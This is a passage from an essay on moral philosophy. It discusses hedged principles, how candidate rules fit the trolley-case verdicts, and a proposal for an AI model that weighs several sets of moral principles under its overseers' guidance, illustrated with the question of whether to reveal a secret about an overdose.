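Väyrynen's hedged principles are meant to allow for exceptions without listing them. On his account, a moral reason has a basis that explains why it is a reason, and the principle holds wherever that basis is present. For example, a hedged principle might be that a request for secrecy is a reason to keep quiet as long as secrecy protects something the person asking is entitled to control. A kidnapper isn't entitled to control where his victim is, so his request is no reason to keep quiet, even though the principle doesn't mention kidnappers.

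Richard Holton suggests a shorter version, in which "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, "and that's it", then it is wrong. Here "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one, so a drafter would still need the other principles. Väyrynen's hedge gives the executor more guidance on what to look for. But "entitled" leaves a lot to the executor's judgment, just as "reasonable" did, so the brevity of a hedged principle doesn't show that the truth behind it is simple.

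### Five trolley cases

Work on the trolley cases, much of it by Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm, is the best-known attempt to refine a moral principle one clause at a time. In each case, someone can save five people at the cost of one life.

- Switch: turn a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
- Bridge: push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley.
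- Transplant: kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others.
- Loop: turn the trolley onto a track that leads back to the five, where one person's body will stop it.
- Turntable: swing the five out of the trolley's path on a turntable, which starts a rockslide that kills someone else.

The top row of the table gives the verdicts that Thomson and Kamm meant their rules to explain. The other rows show simplified versions of those rules.

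| Rule | Switch | Bridge | Transplant | Loop | Turntable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts to explain | allow | forbid | forbid | allow | allow |
| *Save the greater number* | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| The same, *but never by killing* | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| The same, *but never by using someone as a means* | allow | forbid | forbid | forbid | allow |
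| The same, *but only by redirecting an existing threat* | allow | forbid | forbid | allow | forbid |
| The same, *but only if the rescue itself causes the harm, and not a mere means to the rescue* | allow | forbid | forbid | allow | allow |

The rule about redirecting threats resembles a proposal of Thomson's, and the last rule resembles one of Kamm's. Only the last rule matches every verdict, but this is weak evidence for it. Listing the five verdicts takes five bits, while even *Save the greater number* takes 15, so a two-part code is shorter if it lists the verdicts than if it uses any of these rules. Listing the verdicts on all 25 trolley cases in Kamm's index would take at most 25 bits, while a rule with one 25-bit exception takes 40. Asking thousands of people about the same five cases would make the verdicts more reliable but wouldn't add new cases.

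A qualification to a principle needs support from outside the cases that suggested it, and one good sign is that it gives the right answer in a case without trolleys. Philippa Foot described a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but the fumes would leak into another patient's room and kill him. Most people think the hospital shouldn't make it. The rule about using someone as a means wrongly allows it, since nobody uses the sixth patient for anything. Kamm's kind of rule forbids it, because the harm comes from making the gas, which is only a means to the rescue. That counts in its favour, though less than a new case would, since Foot published hers in 1967 and later authors knew it.

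Another check is to change one feature at a time. Suppose reviewers object much less when a switch drops the man from the bridge through a trapdoor than when someone pushes him. Both acts use his body as a means, so the difference would suggest that physical contact influenced the verdicts. Hardly anyone thinks that contact makes killing worse in itself, so a clause that fits these verdicts would be the moral overfitting that Powers describes.

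These checks show whether a qualification explains verdicts, but a shared mistake could pass all of them. Showing that the distinction matters morally requires explaining why it should matter to the people involved. The man on the bridge could at least begin to complain that he would have been used as a tool. It is harder to explain why the distinction between a rescue and a mere means to it should matter to the person under the rockslide, who dies in either case.

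Thomson later changed her mind about the first case, arguing in "Turning the Trolley" (2008) that a bystander may not turn the trolley, partly because he should not force someone else to make a sacrifice he would not choose to make himself. If she was right, and the same holds for Loop and Turntable, the correct verdict is "forbid" in all five cases. The rule *but never by killing* then matches every verdict, and the three more elaborate rules all explain mistaken ones. If the original verdicts were right, that short rule is wrong in three of the five cases. We cannot determine which verdicts are right from the length of the rules or their fit to the verdicts.

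Ross would not expect any of these clauses to be final. He lists a duty not to harm and a duty to help, holds that it is generally wrong to kill one person to keep another alive, and leaves the rest to judgement. A particularist would expect a sixth case to be a counterexample to the last rule, as Loop and Turntable were to the ones before it. Drafters could test whether their rules are getting closer to a pattern by recording how each version does on new cases before they revise it. Later versions should fail less often if the rules are getting closer, but not if there is no pattern or the drafters are fitting noise.

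### Keeping several principle sets

A drafter who can't tell which of the trolley rules is right can keep several principle sets, weight each by its plausibility, and let all of them influence the decision.

Code lengths already supply such weights, but they usually put nearly all the weight on one set. With 400 cases, set A's two-part total was 85 bits shorter than set B's, which makes A 2^85 times as probable. Each new case shifts the odds by about 0.29 bits towards B, so the two sets become equally probable at around 700 cases. Near that point, about 46 cases are enough to move the odds from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B. Outside that range, using the mixture is practically the same as choosing the set with the shorter total. The weights shift this fast because the calculation treats every verdict as independent evidence, which exaggerates how much drafters learn from reviewers who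 make the same mistakes.

Maximum entropy morality, a speculative proposal from August 2026, would have an AI system deliberately spread its weights across a wide range of value systems and give up its uncertainty only as far as new moral evidence requires. Entropy measures how spread out the weights are. Evidence constrains the weights, and the system moves to the nearest set that satisfies the constraint, measured by relative entropy from the old weights. The system must stay within fixed limits, which include basic rights for existing people, human oversight, and a strong presumption against permanently closing off options.

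Suppose the assistant gives *Keep every secret* a weight of 0.5, *Keep secrets unless a life is in danger, then tell* a weight of 0.3, and *Prevent serious harm* a weight of 0.2. After much discussion of the overdose, its overseers require that the two sets that favour telling the father have a total weight of 0.95. The nearest weights that meet this requirement are 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38. Those two sets keep their ratio of three to two, because the discussion gave no reason to prefer one of them. This is a sensible way to learn, but the result depends on the figure of 0.95, which the overseers had to supply. The proposal leaves open what should count as moral evidence.

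The assistant then has to act on the mixture of principle sets. It could draw one set at random for each case, as the randomized predictors in PAC-Bayes bounds do, but it would then stay silent in one overdose case out of 20. It could follow the set with the largest weight, but then the other sets would have no effect on its choices. The proposal starts from a third method, which scores each option under every set, multiplies each score by that set's weight and adds the results.

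The sets need a common scale for this. Suppose each has 100 points to spread over all the situations it covers, and consider three new weights.

| Principle set | Weight | Points on the overdose | Points on a surprise party |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep every secret* | 0.60 | 1 for silence | 1 for silence |
| *Keep secrets unless a life is in danger, then tell* | 0.39 | 40 for telling | 0.6 for silence |
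| *Always reveal surprise parties* | 0.01 | 0 | 100 for telling |

In the overdose case, telling scores 15.6 points and silence 0.6, even though the most plausible set favours silence. This gives a rare, grave case the weight it lacked under the frequency filters and per-rule penalties. But the assistant also spoils the surprise party, where telling scores 1 point and silence about 0.83, because of a rule it considers 99 per cent likely to be wrong.

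To counter this danger from "fanatical" theories, the proposal suggests a strict penalty on complexity, which brings back the simplicity prior and its dependence on a language. The penalty wouldn't help here, since *Always reveal surprise parties* is a very short rule. The proposal also suggests measuring how narrowly a theory concentrates its value. That would count against the rule about parties, but also against the set that puts 40 of its 100 points on overdoses. Capping the points for any one situation has the same drawback.

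Weighting also favors repeated ideas. If ten drafters submit *Keep every secret* in slightly different words, and each version gets its own weight, the idea counts ten times. The proposal would discount similar theories, which requires a measure of how similar two moral theories are. That measure would have to determine whether two sets are nearly the same when they agree on every ordinary secret and disagree only about the overdose.

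The proposal's caution about irreversible acts doesn't settle the overdose case either. The girl's death and the assistant's telling a secret would both be irreversible, so someone still has to judge that one is far worse than the other.

A mixture of principle sets is also harder for people to predict. With one set, a woman wondering whether the assistant will tell her brother about her pregnancy could ask which clauses affect her. With several, she would also need to know their weights and how many points each puts on her situation, and the answer could change between the day she confides in the assistant and the day her brother asks.
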